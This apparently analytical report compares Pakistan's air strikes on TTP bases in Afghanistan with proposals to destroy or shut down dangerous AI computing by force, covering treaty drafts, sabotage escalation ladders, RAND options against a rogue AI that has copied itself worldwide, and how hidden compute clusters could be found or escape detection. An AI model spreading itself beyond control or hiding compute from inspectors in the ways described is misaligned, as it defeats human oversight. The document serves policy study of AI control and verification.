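UN experts think al-Qaeda still wants to attack the West. In February 2026 the Monitoring Team said al-Qaeda's desire to carry out attacks abroad was undiminished and that it preferred "spectacular" operations to the simpler ones the Islamic State encourages. By August the team considered al-Qaeda's ability to carry them out unclear. The White House's May 2026 counterterrorism strategy goes further, listing al-Qaeda among five groups with both the intent and the capability to attack the United States. This assessment covers the whole network, including affiliates outside Afghanistan, so it does not necessarily contradict the DIA.

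### Containment or patient rebuilding

Analysts explain al-Qaeda's restraint in two ways. The first is that the Taliban are containing it. The Taliban want recognition, trade and an end to sanctions, and they know that an attack on America could bring down their government a second time. They can also enforce unpopular orders. Their ban on growing opium poppies has kept cultivation more than 95 per cent below its 2022 level, despite deadly protests by farmers. Supervising a hundred al-Qaeda members should be easier than enforcing that ban.

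The Taliban have also put some foreign militants on the payroll. About 250 members of the Turkistan Islamic Party reportedly joined the Taliban police in 2025, and fighters from a Tajik group earn $200 to $300 a month. These jobs give the militants a reason to obey the Taliban, but also give them cover and official protection.

The Long War Journal argues that al-Qaeda is rebuilding and is limiting its plots for now to protect its haven, not because it lacks the means to carry them out. By July 2024 UN reports had placed its training camps in 12 provinces, along with religious schools, safe houses and a weapons store. Saif al-Adel had just urged loyal Muslims to go to Afghanistan and learn from the Taliban's experience.

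The camps are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Fewer than a dozen core members could not staff camps in 12 provinces, so most of the sites must be small or depend on AQIS and other groups. The UN Monitoring Team recently examined several years of satellite images of suspected camps and found construction with no obvious civilian use, but could not confirm what the sites were for. Training people to ambush Pakistani soldiers is also different from preparing an attack in New York. In its last several reports, the team has recorded no change in al-Qaeda's strength, which a steady build-up should have increased.

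AQIS is better evidence for the idea that restraint is partly a performance. It has operated under the name of Ittihad-ul-Mujahideen Pakistan, an umbrella group that appeared in April 2025 and claimed more than 150 attacks within months. The DIA thinks AQIS does this to avoid the Taliban's scrutiny and to deny involvement. If AQIS can evade the Taliban's rules in Pakistan, al-Qaeda's core might do the same for an attack further away. But the Taliban may enforce those rules less strictly when Pakistan is the target, which limits the comparison.

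The dispute could be better judged by looking at who passes through the camps. Pilots, specialists in explosives for aircraft, or recruits with Western passports would suggest preparations for attacks abroad, while Pakistani and Central Asian fighters would suggest preparations for regional wars. Interrogating captured plotters could also show whether anyone in Afghanistan had given them orders. More years without an attack would not settle the dispute, because both accounts predict them. Orders against attacks abroad from the Taliban's leader would not settle it either, since Mullah Omar's opposition did not stop bin Laden in 2001.

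If the Taliban arrested or expelled an al-Qaeda commander for disobeying them by planning an attack abroad, that would be strong evidence that they were containing the group. If they discovered such a plan and only moved him to another house, that would suggest they were protecting the group from the consequences.

For now the evidence favours containment, mainly because al-Qaeda's numbers have stayed small and the DIA does not see it rebuilding its ability to attack. But containment depends on a choice that the Taliban could reverse, and the United States might learn of the change late. Al-Qaeda has already become less discreet. On 28 April 2026 it publicly endorsed the TTP's war against Pakistan for the first time and called for the overthrow of the Pakistani government, while the Taliban were still denying that al-Qaeda was in Afghanistan.

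## Pakistan's air strikes on militant bases in Afghanistan

The United States has rarely bombed Afghanistan since it withdrew, but Pakistan has done so repeatedly. Its main target is Tehrik-i-Taliban Pakistan (TTP), which attacks Pakistan from Afghan territory. Pakistan is now bombing the Afghan Taliban, whom it sheltered while they fought American troops, because they harbor its enemies.

### How the TTP moved to Afghanistan

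The Pakistani army invaded North Waziristan, then the TTP's main base, in June 2014, a week after militants attacked Karachi airport. The offensive drove about a million residents from their homes, but many militants had expected it and left beforehand. That December, TTP gunmen killed about 150 people, most of them children, at an army-run school in Peshawar, but the group then lost ground. In *Afghanistan-Pakistan*, Saint-Mézard (2026) attributes this to the army's operations and to American drone strikes, which killed three TTP leaders in succession. In the later 2010s, many TTP members took refuge with the Afghan Taliban and fought beside them against NATO.

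The offensive had closed the TTP's haven in Pakistan, but the benefit faded once the group had a friendly government in Afghanistan. Several hundred of its fighters got out of Afghan prisons in the summer of 2021, and a new leader, Noor Wali Mehsud, made the group more cohesive. Pakistan did not see the danger at first. Imran Khan, then prime minister, said the Afghans had "broken the shackles of slavery" (Al-Monitor, 2026). In 2022 his government opened talks with the TTP, mediated by the Taliban, but the talks failed by the end of the year.

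In December 2025 the UN Monitoring Team estimated that the TTP had around 6,000 fighters, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 December 2025 from the Chair* (2025). They live in the Afghan border provinces of Khost, Kunar, Nangarhar, Paktika and Paktiya. Mehsud reportedly spends time in Kabul, and one member state told the team that his family received about $43,000 a month from the Taliban. Two months later UN experts reported that the TTP had greater freedom and support in Afghanistan and had acquired sophisticated weapons, according to Arab News' *UN report says Pakistani Taliban getting Afghan support, could pose extra-regional threat* (2026).

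### Why the Taliban do not expel the TTP

The Taliban and the TTP share an ideology, family ties and years of fighting on the same side. Saint-Mézard adds that the TTP gives the Taliban some leverage over Pakistan, a much stronger neighbour, and that a crackdown might drive TTP fighters to ISIS-K, which former TTP members founded. ACLED's *The TTP's resurgence lies at the heart of the Afghanistan-Pakistan dispute* (2026) also cites the fear of defections.

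The Monitoring Team found that some senior Taliban increasingly regard the TTP as a liability, but it thought the Taliban were unlikely to act against the group and might be unable to if they tried. The TTP has about 60 times as many men in Afghanistan as al-Qaeda, so the Taliban's success in restraining al-Qaeda is weak evidence that they could disarm the TTP. The fear of defections also makes it hard to tell whether the Taliban are unwilling or unable to act, since a government sure of beating the TTP and ISIS-K together would have less reason to worry about defections.

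### From occasional strikes to open war

Pakistani aircraft bombed Khost and Kunar in April 2022. Afghan officials reported 47 deaths, and Pakistan did not acknowledge the attack. It acknowledged strikes in March 2024, after militants killed seven of its soldiers. In December 2024 it bombed Paktika, where the Taliban said 46 people died, mostly women and children. In *TTP and the Escalating Islamabad-Kabul Security Crisis*, Nasar describes air strikes in Afghanistan as a departure from Pakistan's traditional counterinsurgency.

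On 7 October 2025 the TTP killed 11 soldiers in an ambush in Kurram, in the former tribal areas. Two days later Pakistan reportedly tried to kill Mehsud in Kabul. Afghan Eye (2026) calls this Pakistan's first direct military attack on the Afghan capital. The Taliban said people had only heard a sonic boom from Pakistani jets. Mehsud survived and released a video from Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province, but South Asian Voices (2026) reports that the operation seems to have killed at least two other senior TTP members. Afghan forces retaliated along the border, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 15 October.

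Pakistan also applied economic pressure. It closed the border, which cost Afghanistan an estimated $1 million a day, and it has deported nearly a million Afghans.

The ceasefire broke down completely in February 2026. After a TTP assault in Bajaur and the ISIS-K bombing of a Shia mosque in Islamabad, Pakistan bombed Nangarhar and Paktika on 21 and 22 February. A Pakistani official said the strikes destroyed seven TTP camps and killed more than 80 militants (Arab News, *Pakistan killed over 80 militants in strikes on TTP camps in Afghanistan*, 2026). On 26 February the Taliban attacked Pakistani border posts and claimed to have captured several. Pakistan responded within hours by bombing military sites and weapons depots in Kabul, Kandahar and elsewhere. The next day its defence minister declared "open war". Pakistan claimed to have killed hundreds of Taliban fighters (Jamal, *Pakistan declares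 “open war” on Afghanistan*, 2026). Afghan drones attacked Islamabad and nearby Rawalpindi.

The fighting caused 764 civilian casualties between 26 January and 31 March, including 372 deaths, according to the United Nations' *The situation in Afghanistan and its implications for international peace and security* (2026). Just over half of the casualties came from an air strike on 16 March that hit the Omid Drug Rehabilitation Hospital in Kabul, killing at least 269 people and injuring 122, mostly patients. Pakistan's embassy told the UN mission that its actions that night were "directed solely against terrorist and military infrastructure". That statement concerns Pakistan's intended targets, and it could be true even if the pilots misidentified the building or a bomb missed its target.

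Civilian deaths continued after the most intense phase. On 27 April, shelling in Kunar killed 7 civilians and wounded 81, including students and professors at a university. Pakistan's information ministry dismissed media reports of civilian casualties there as false.

### The strikes since June 2026

More than a month of calm ended on 10 June, according to CBS News' *Pakistani airstrikes kill at least 13 in Afghanistan, Taliban says* (2026). In The Pioneer's *Pakistan confirms Air Strikes on alleged TTP hideouts in Afghanistan* (2026), Pakistan said it had destroyed a training centre, an ammunition store, a hideout and an operations base after attacks on its security posts.

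At the end of June, an attack in Karachi killed three paramilitary troops. Pakistan responded with air strikes and a ground operation along the border, according to Times of Oman's *Pakistan says it struck militant targets in Afghanistan* (2026). The Taliban then said they had carried out air strikes on Islamic State hideouts inside Pakistan, according to India TV News' *Afghanistan strikes ISIS bases inside Pakistan after deadly border attack* (2026). This was the same justification Pakistan had given for its strikes, and American intelligence had already reported ISIS-K training camps in Pakistan.

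The border was relatively quiet for the next three months. Shahzad reports in *What has turned the Afghan Taliban and Pakistan from partners to foes?* (2026) that Pakistan then attacked twice in four days, hitting ten places on 24 September. Pakistan said militants had used these sites to store drones and launch them at Pakistan, but Kabul denied sending any drones. A week later, Pakistan bombed Kunar and Helmand, according to *Taliban say Pakistani airstrikes in Afghanistan kill 9 civilians* (2026) from Iran's state-run Press TV.

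Pakistan's latest strike, on the night of 7 December, hit a different target, a compound in Nimroz where it said militants had planned an attack on the Reko Diq copper and gold project in Balochistan. Gunmen killed five Pakistanis, two South Africans and an Australian in that attack on 5 December. The Baloch Liberation Front, a secular separatist group, claimed responsibility, according to The Straits Times' *Pakistani airstrikes kill at least 3 security personnel in Afghanistan's Nimroz province* (2026). WGAU's *Pakistan says strike on militant site killed 3 dozen militants* (2026) reported that Pakistan also accused India of organising the attack. India and Afghanistan denied the accusations.

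The two governments give very different accounts of who died.

| Strikes in 2026 | Pakistan's account | Afghan account |
|---|---|---|
| 21–22 February | More than 80 militants | Civilians |
| 10 June | 26 militants | 13 civilians, 11 of them children |
| Late June | Militant targets | 36 civilians |
| 21–24 September | 28 militants in the first round | 7 civilians in both rounds |
| 1 October | 22 militants | 9 women and children |
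| 7–8 December | More than three dozen militants | 3 police officers |

Both governments have reasons to mislead. Pakistan wants to show that it hits only militants, and the Taliban cannot admit that TTP fighters died while denying that the group is in Afghanistan. Some of the accounts may be partly compatible, because a bomb that kills a commander at home may also kill his children.

### Mediation

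Qatar and Turkey, joined by Saudi Arabia, pressed for the October 2025 ceasefire, but the talks stalled in late November. In March 2026 the three countries obtained a pause for the Eid al-Fitr holiday, though shelling continued in some border districts. Pakistan ended the pause on 26 March and said it would keep fighting until it achieved its objectives.

China then hosted officials from both sides in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, from 1 to 7 April. It announced that they had agreed to discuss "a comprehensive plan" and had identified the main issues. China is worried about Uighur militants in Afghanistan. Khattak's *With Billions At Stake, China Steps Up Efforts To End Pakistan-Taliban Conflict* also points to China's financial interests.

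After the Urumqi talks, Pakistan said it still wanted "written and verifiable assurances" that nobody would use Afghan soil for terrorism against it. The Taliban would find verification hard to accept, because inspectors would be looking for camps the Taliban say do not exist. In September, Pakistan praised China's efforts but made further talks depend on action against militants, according to Ariana News' *Pakistan says continued talks on Afghanistan depend on action against terrorist groups* (2026). Khaama Press' *Taliban Says Pakistan Rejects Dialogue* (2026) reports that by the end of October the Taliban's spokesman was saying that mediators still carried messages but Pakistan refused dialogue.

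Other governments have given Pakistan little reason to stop the strikes. The Trump administration has generally supported the campaign as self-defence, and Saint-Mézard thinks this encouraged Pakistan to intensify it. India has moved closer to the Taliban. It was hosting the Taliban's foreign minister when Pakistan attacked Kabul in October 2025, and it announced that it would reopen its embassy there. Pakistan fears encirclement by India and Afghanistan, so the visit may have hardened its position.

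### Did the strikes reduce TTP attacks?

Published counts of TTP violence in 2025 differ by a factor of almost six, mainly because they measure different things.

| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates cited by the UN Monitoring Team | More than 600 | Attacks up to early November |
| ACLED | More than 1,000 | Violent incidents involving the TTP, over the whole year |
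| The TTP | 3,573 | Operations the group claims to have carried out |

The UN figure would reach about 700 by the end of the year if attacks continued at the same pace. ACLED's total is higher partly because it includes clashes with security forces, some of which the army may have started. The TTP's figure comes from ICPS's *The Changing Contours of Pakistan-Afghanistan Relations*, which also reports the group's claim to have killed 3,481 enemies. Saint-Mézard counts more than 660 soldiers and paramilitaries and 580 civilians killed in militant attacks that year, not all of them by the TTP. The group therefore claims nearly three times as many deaths as all militants seem to have caused. It may also count small shootings that nobody else records.

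These figures come from different sources, so a trend can be fairly judged only by comparing one source's counts over time. ACLED has recorded more militancy in Pakistan every year since 2022, and it counted more TTP attacks and clashes in early 2026 than in the same weeks of 2025. The strikes of October 2025 therefore did not reverse the rise. They might have slowed it, but there is no comparable group that Pakistan did not strike against which to measure the effect.

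ACLED published that comparison on 27 February, the day Pakistan declared open war, so it does not cover the heavier bombing that followed. The evidence since then is indirect. Militants have continued to launch attacks serious enough for Pakistan to retaliate, but this does not show whether attacks have become less frequent. Even if attacks fell after a round of strikes, that would be weak evidence that the strikes worked, because Pakistan usually bombs after an unusually bad week, and a quieter week would probably follow anyway.

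The TTP does not seem to have shrunk. The Monitoring Team's estimate of its strength was no lower in late 2026 than a year earlier, though the estimates are too rough to rule out a modest change. Pakistan claims to have killed at least 156 militants in total in the February, June, September and October strikes in the table. Even if all of them belonged to the TTP, that is less than 3 per cent of its strength, and the group could probably replace them within months.

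### What a strong neighbour can do from the air

Pakistan has several advantages that the United States has lacked since 2021. The TTP is based mainly in provinces along the border, so Pakistani aircraft can reach it quickly. The Taliban have no fighter jets to stop them. The ISI worked with the Taliban for decades and should know their commanders, allies and routes far better than analysts in Qatar do. Yet Pakistan missed Mehsud in Kabul, and its advantages did not prevent the disaster at the Omid hospital.

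Pakistan has also shown no wish to occupy Afghanistan. This spares it most of the burden of the American war, but it leaves the Taliban in control of the ground, and they can let a bombed camp reopen. Pakistan's strikes come in bursts, with lulls of a month or more, so TTP fighters have less reason to live in hiding than militants in Waziristan had under constant American surveillance.

Since February, Pakistan has increasingly used force against the Taliban themselves, a case of what Pearlman and Atzili call triadic coercion. So far the Taliban have fought back rather than turn against the TTP. Pakistan can make them poorer and destroy their weapons, but it can hardly threaten their rule without a ground invasion, and they refused to give up bin Laden even when the United States threatened it. They also responded to the border closure by trading more with Iran, which became their largest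 trading partner in 2025, though the war in Iran has since made that route unreliable.

South Asian Voices argues that Pakistan should replace periodic bombing with steady pressure, including calibrated support for the Taliban's Afghan opponents. That support could backfire, because a Taliban government fighting a rebellion would have fewer men to spare for restraining the TTP. It is unwilling to restrain the group now, and might then be unable to.

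Its proposal is more convincing on Pakistan itself. Courts, police and public services remain weak in the former tribal areas, and South Asian Voices warns that the TTP could recruit there even without an Afghan haven. ACLED similarly argues that blaming Afghanistan lets Pakistan deflect attention from its own failings, including its reluctance to negotiate with Pashtun groups or mount a sustained offensive. Local people strongly oppose another large operation (Small Wars Journal, 2026), and the army has turned to small raids based on intelligence. Militants can avoid a larger offensive by crossing into Afghanistan, as many did in 2014.

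## Proposals to destroy or shut down dangerous computing by force

Some writers on AI risk want governments to be ready to bomb data centres, much as Pakistan bombs militant bases in Afghanistan. Their proposals range from a general call for air strikes to draft treaties with rules on evidence and targets.

### Yudkowsky's call for air strikes

In March 2023 a group of researchers and executives asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, thought this far too weak because he expected AI smarter than people to kill everyone. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for Time magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) called on governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, and to track every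 GPU sold.

Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In his proposal, building the cluster would justify an attack, whatever its owner planned to do with it. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

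Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, but he proposed risking war, not starting a nuclear war.

A simple comparison shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a strike lowers the chance of extinction by *r* and raises the chance of nuclear war by *q*, and extinction would be *k* times as bad as the war. The strike is worthwhile if

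*r* × *k* > *q*

If extinction is ten times as bad as the war and the strike carries a 5 per cent risk of war, the strike must lower the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point to be justified. Yudkowsky thinks the AI race will probably end in extinction, so he could easily believe that a strike would do this, but a critic who thinks the danger is remote would not. Even on Yudkowsky's view, *r* could be small if the owner or someone else would soon build another cluster.

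### Mutual sabotage between rival states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) address both great-power rivalry and human extinction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state about to build it would frighten its rivals into sabotaging the project, and that expecting this sabotage should deter every state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

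Each state would decide for itself when a rival's project threatened its survival. It could then escalate in five steps:

1. Its spies find out where and how the rival is developing AI.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training, so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centres' cooling or power supply.
4. Physical attacks destroy the data centres.
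5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, as in other conflicts.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step is probably unnecessary, because sabotage could do enough damage. They also advise states to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The paper has a separate plan for terrorists and other rogue actors, who are harder to deter. Governments would treat advanced AI chips much as they treat the materials for nuclear weapons, licensing sales, recording where each chip is and inspecting the sites that hold them. Manufacturers would add features that disable a chip if someone moves it to a forbidden place. Developers would also protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, from theft. A terrorist group with a secret computing cluster is the closest counterpart to al-Qaeda in Kandahar, and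 the paper's main defense against it is to keep the group from getting chips.

### Draft treaties with force as a last resort

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would let any member state attack on "credible evidence" that a state or group, even one outside the treaty, is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to. The attacker could use cyberattacks, seize chips, or bomb AI hardware and facilities that directly support the work.

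Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or change the regime. It does not need permission in advance, but a 15-member council reviews the attack afterwards. Members also promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows the rules.

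Inspections are meant to make attacks less likely. A majority of the council can order an inspection, and the state concerned must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

MIRI published a later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would put the United States and China in charge. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council would initially consist of these two countries and act only when both agree. The council would review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate, so either country could apparently block a ruling against itself. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

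Both drafts ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a computer performs. They also forbid unmonitored clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second, so the time a cluster of 16 would need to reach the training limit is

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

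In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed. A cluster of 1,600 chips could do it in just over a week. The 16-chip limit therefore gives inspectors time to find a small cluster before it completes a forbidden run.

### Unclear triggers and poor visibility

Nobody can test whether an unfinished system will become superintelligent. The draft on the book's website avoids this problem by treating any unauthorised training above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an attacker would need evidence of the training but not proof that the system would be dangerous.

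This makes the trigger clearer but also very broad. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times the permitted computation. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the permitted amount, and none was superintelligent. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows what scale is dangerous, that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic, and that better methods keep making models of a given scale more capable. These are good reasons for a cautious limit on training, but a government would need stronger evidence of danger to justify bombing another country for exceeding it.

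The trigger for mutual sabotage is vaguer. Hendrycks and colleagues give special attention to "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and quickly build better successors. But AI can take over research gradually, by writing more of the code and running more of the experiments, so two governments could disagree in good faith about when a project had reached that point.

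Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot observe one another's progress as reliably as mutual sabotage requires. Power use, chip sales and whistleblowers may reveal a large site, but satellite images would not show a better algorithm.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip within three years to cover systems of the same ability. They therefore want to restrict research on more efficient training as well as chips, though small research teams are much harder to detect than data centres.

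A state with poor intelligence can attack too late or attack the wrong building, as the United States may have done in Sudan in 1998. It could just as easily misjudge a data centre, because a building full of chips looks much the same from outside whether the chips are training a forbidden system or running a permitted one.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorsed the idea, so governments can only choose whether to prepare for such threats and make them more stable. That is a good argument for agreeing on inspections and on which actions would provoke an attack. But AI progress would still be hard to see, and governments that expect sabotage have more reason to hide their work.

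### Escalation between nuclear powers

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading about timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack and can wait until it is sure that one has happened, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, therefore describes the threatened attacks as preventive. A state that fears it is running out of time has a reason to act on weak evidence, and its rival has a reason to finish quickly.

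Michael Mazarr warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. He favours mutual restraint and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States prepare to withstand hostile uses of AI rather than try to slow its development.

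Scher and colleagues reject relying on resilience because some AI-enabled weapons may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against. They also doubt that any defence would work against superintelligence. Even if they are right that resilience is not enough, bombing a nuclear-armed state would still be unsafe. They put most of their effort into verification that could make an attack unnecessary.

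The ban on retaliation offers limited protection against escalation because it binds only treaty members, and even they might break it. A member might keep its promise if another member bombed a rule-breaking private company on its territory, but it would be much less likely to do so if the target were its own military project.

The UN Charter would also still protect such a state. The draft on the book's website relies on the right of self-defence, including pre-emptive action. Governments that reject the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would probably find this argument even less acceptable, because the United States invoked that doctrine after al-Qaeda had attacked it, whereas a data centre might be years from harming anyone.

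### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026

In March 2026, Iran struck targets in the Gulf in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. On 1 March, "objects" hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates, causing sparks and a fire, according to a company notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. About 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region failed.

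The next day two of Amazon's availability zones in the UAE had no power, according to bne IntelliNews' *Amazon Web Services faces power outages in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Each zone is one or more data centres. Amazon has three zones in the UAE so that customers can keep working if one fails, but many could not easily cope with losing two at once.

Amazon later said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby drone strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings, cut off power and in some cases required firefighting, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company expected recovery to be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage".

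The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports high error rates and reduced availability in both countries, which means some requests still succeeded. The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride-sharing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The US military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its work.

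Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain service again about three weeks later. Amazon did not confirm whether its buildings were directly damaged this time, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). It was helping customers move their work to servers elsewhere in the world, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). The company asked customers in the affected regions to keep moving their work, in a statement quoted in The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

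These statements show that problems in the region lasted more than three weeks, though some services may have been down for less time. A bank with a copy of its data in Europe could restart there while Amazon repaired the buildings, which gave it more options than a bank that had kept everything in the Gulf.

A few drones were therefore enough to disable large commercial data centres. But these were civilian sites that had no defences of their own and that nobody had tried to hide. The harm also spread well beyond their owner, because thousands of businesses can share one site. The draft on the book's website would reduce this problem by having members keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible. But people operating a secret cluster would have no reason to comply, and might prefer to put it beside computers that hold hospital records to deter an attack.

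### Shutting down networks

Bombing one building would not stop a rogue AI that had copied itself to computers around the world. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. He considered only an AI that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He left out physical strikes on computing and power facilities because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

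The most destructive measure is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. At the highest field strength, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up about 500 volts. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, reducing the voltage to about 50 volts, and many data centres have similar protection. The pulse might damage the electricity grid more than the AI's chips.

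One warhead would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads. Other nuclear powers could mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate. The attack could also leave people without power or communications while any AI on shielded machines kept running.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but would still do enormous harm. Factories, banks, emergency services, traffic systems and armed forces all depend on it. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

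- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that data should follow. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States.
- The operators of the root servers for the domain name system could turn them off. These servers help computers translate website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 operators are American, but stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
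- Governments could cut undersea cables and disconnect the exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some.

The second method, for example, could hurt people more than a capable AI, because people need website names much more. None of the three methods would destroy the AI. At best they would stop it from spreading or coordinating its copies, and people would have to hunt for those copies without the internet.

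The last measure is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would multiply and use up the computing power it needed, which could also slow or disable computers that people rely on. Others would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. To win, these programs might need so much independence that their makers could lose control of them too. But their makers could run them on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power one machine at a time.

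Vermeer thinks these programs are more promising than the other two measures but highly speculative, and concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He recommends that governments plan together before a crisis so that they can coordinate many local actions. For example, if they know which data centres an AI is using, they could cut the power to those sites and leave the rest of the network running.

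## How hidden compute differs from a terrorist camp as a target

Vermeer suggests cutting the power to data centres that a rogue AI is using, but this works only if governments can find and reach them. The United States faced the same two problems with al-Qaeda. It closed the Afghan camps within about two months of invading, but took almost ten years to find bin Laden.

Hidden compute can also take very different forms. A large cluster has tens of thousands of AI chips in one place, enough to train a leading model. Running a copy of a trained model takes far fewer chips. They might fill a single cabinet, and one AI could run on many such sets in different buildings. Studies of how to verify AI agreements do not compare these targets with terrorist camps, so the comparisons with Afghanistan below are inferences.

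### Finding the target

American agencies knew where al-Qaeda's main camps were but lost track of bin Laden once he gave up phones and visitors. A large computing cluster is more like the camps, because it uses too much electricity and gives off too much heat to pass easily for an ordinary building.

A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, according to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. The power a cluster needs is therefore

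100,000 chips × 1.3 kilowatts = 130 megawatts

1,000 chips × 1.3 kilowatts = 1.3 megawatts

Chips rarely run at full power, but cooling adds to the load. Allowing for both, Parshall estimates about 1.6 kilowatts per chip at the electricity meter, which would raise the larger figure to about 160 megawatts.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as sites get smaller. Cooling equipment is the main clue visible from above.

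| H100 chips | Rated power | Cooling equipment visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.13 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. In one test, a program that searches satellite images for them found every one above that size and missed all four smaller ones. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres that large, few enough for analysts to examine individually. A steady power draw of 1.3 megawatts is much less distinctive, because many factories and refrigerated buildings also run day and night.

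Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also cannot rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end of that range would be hard to hide.

Power companies can detect much smaller loads than satellites can. A set of 16 H100 chips uses about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households. Sacramento's utility once flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, to help police find cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as a 16-chip set. The utility there looked for theft by comparing the power entering each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and eventually cut it by more than 80 per cent.

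This method cannot single out chips that share a meter with a much larger customer, so inspectors would have to visit. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that power records alone could not rule out for a 16-chip set. If *N* sites are possible and *k* of them have hidden chips, the number of random visits needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one is

*N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*))

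Parshall applied this reasoning to distributed training, in which many sites train one model together. Each site keeps a full copy, trains it on its own share of the data, and periodically exchanges updates with the others. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, would need about 131 sets of 16 chips. Finding one set would take about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year if inspectors had two years. A run a tenth as large would need only 13 sets, and finding one would take about 24,000 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that America's workplace safety agency makes.

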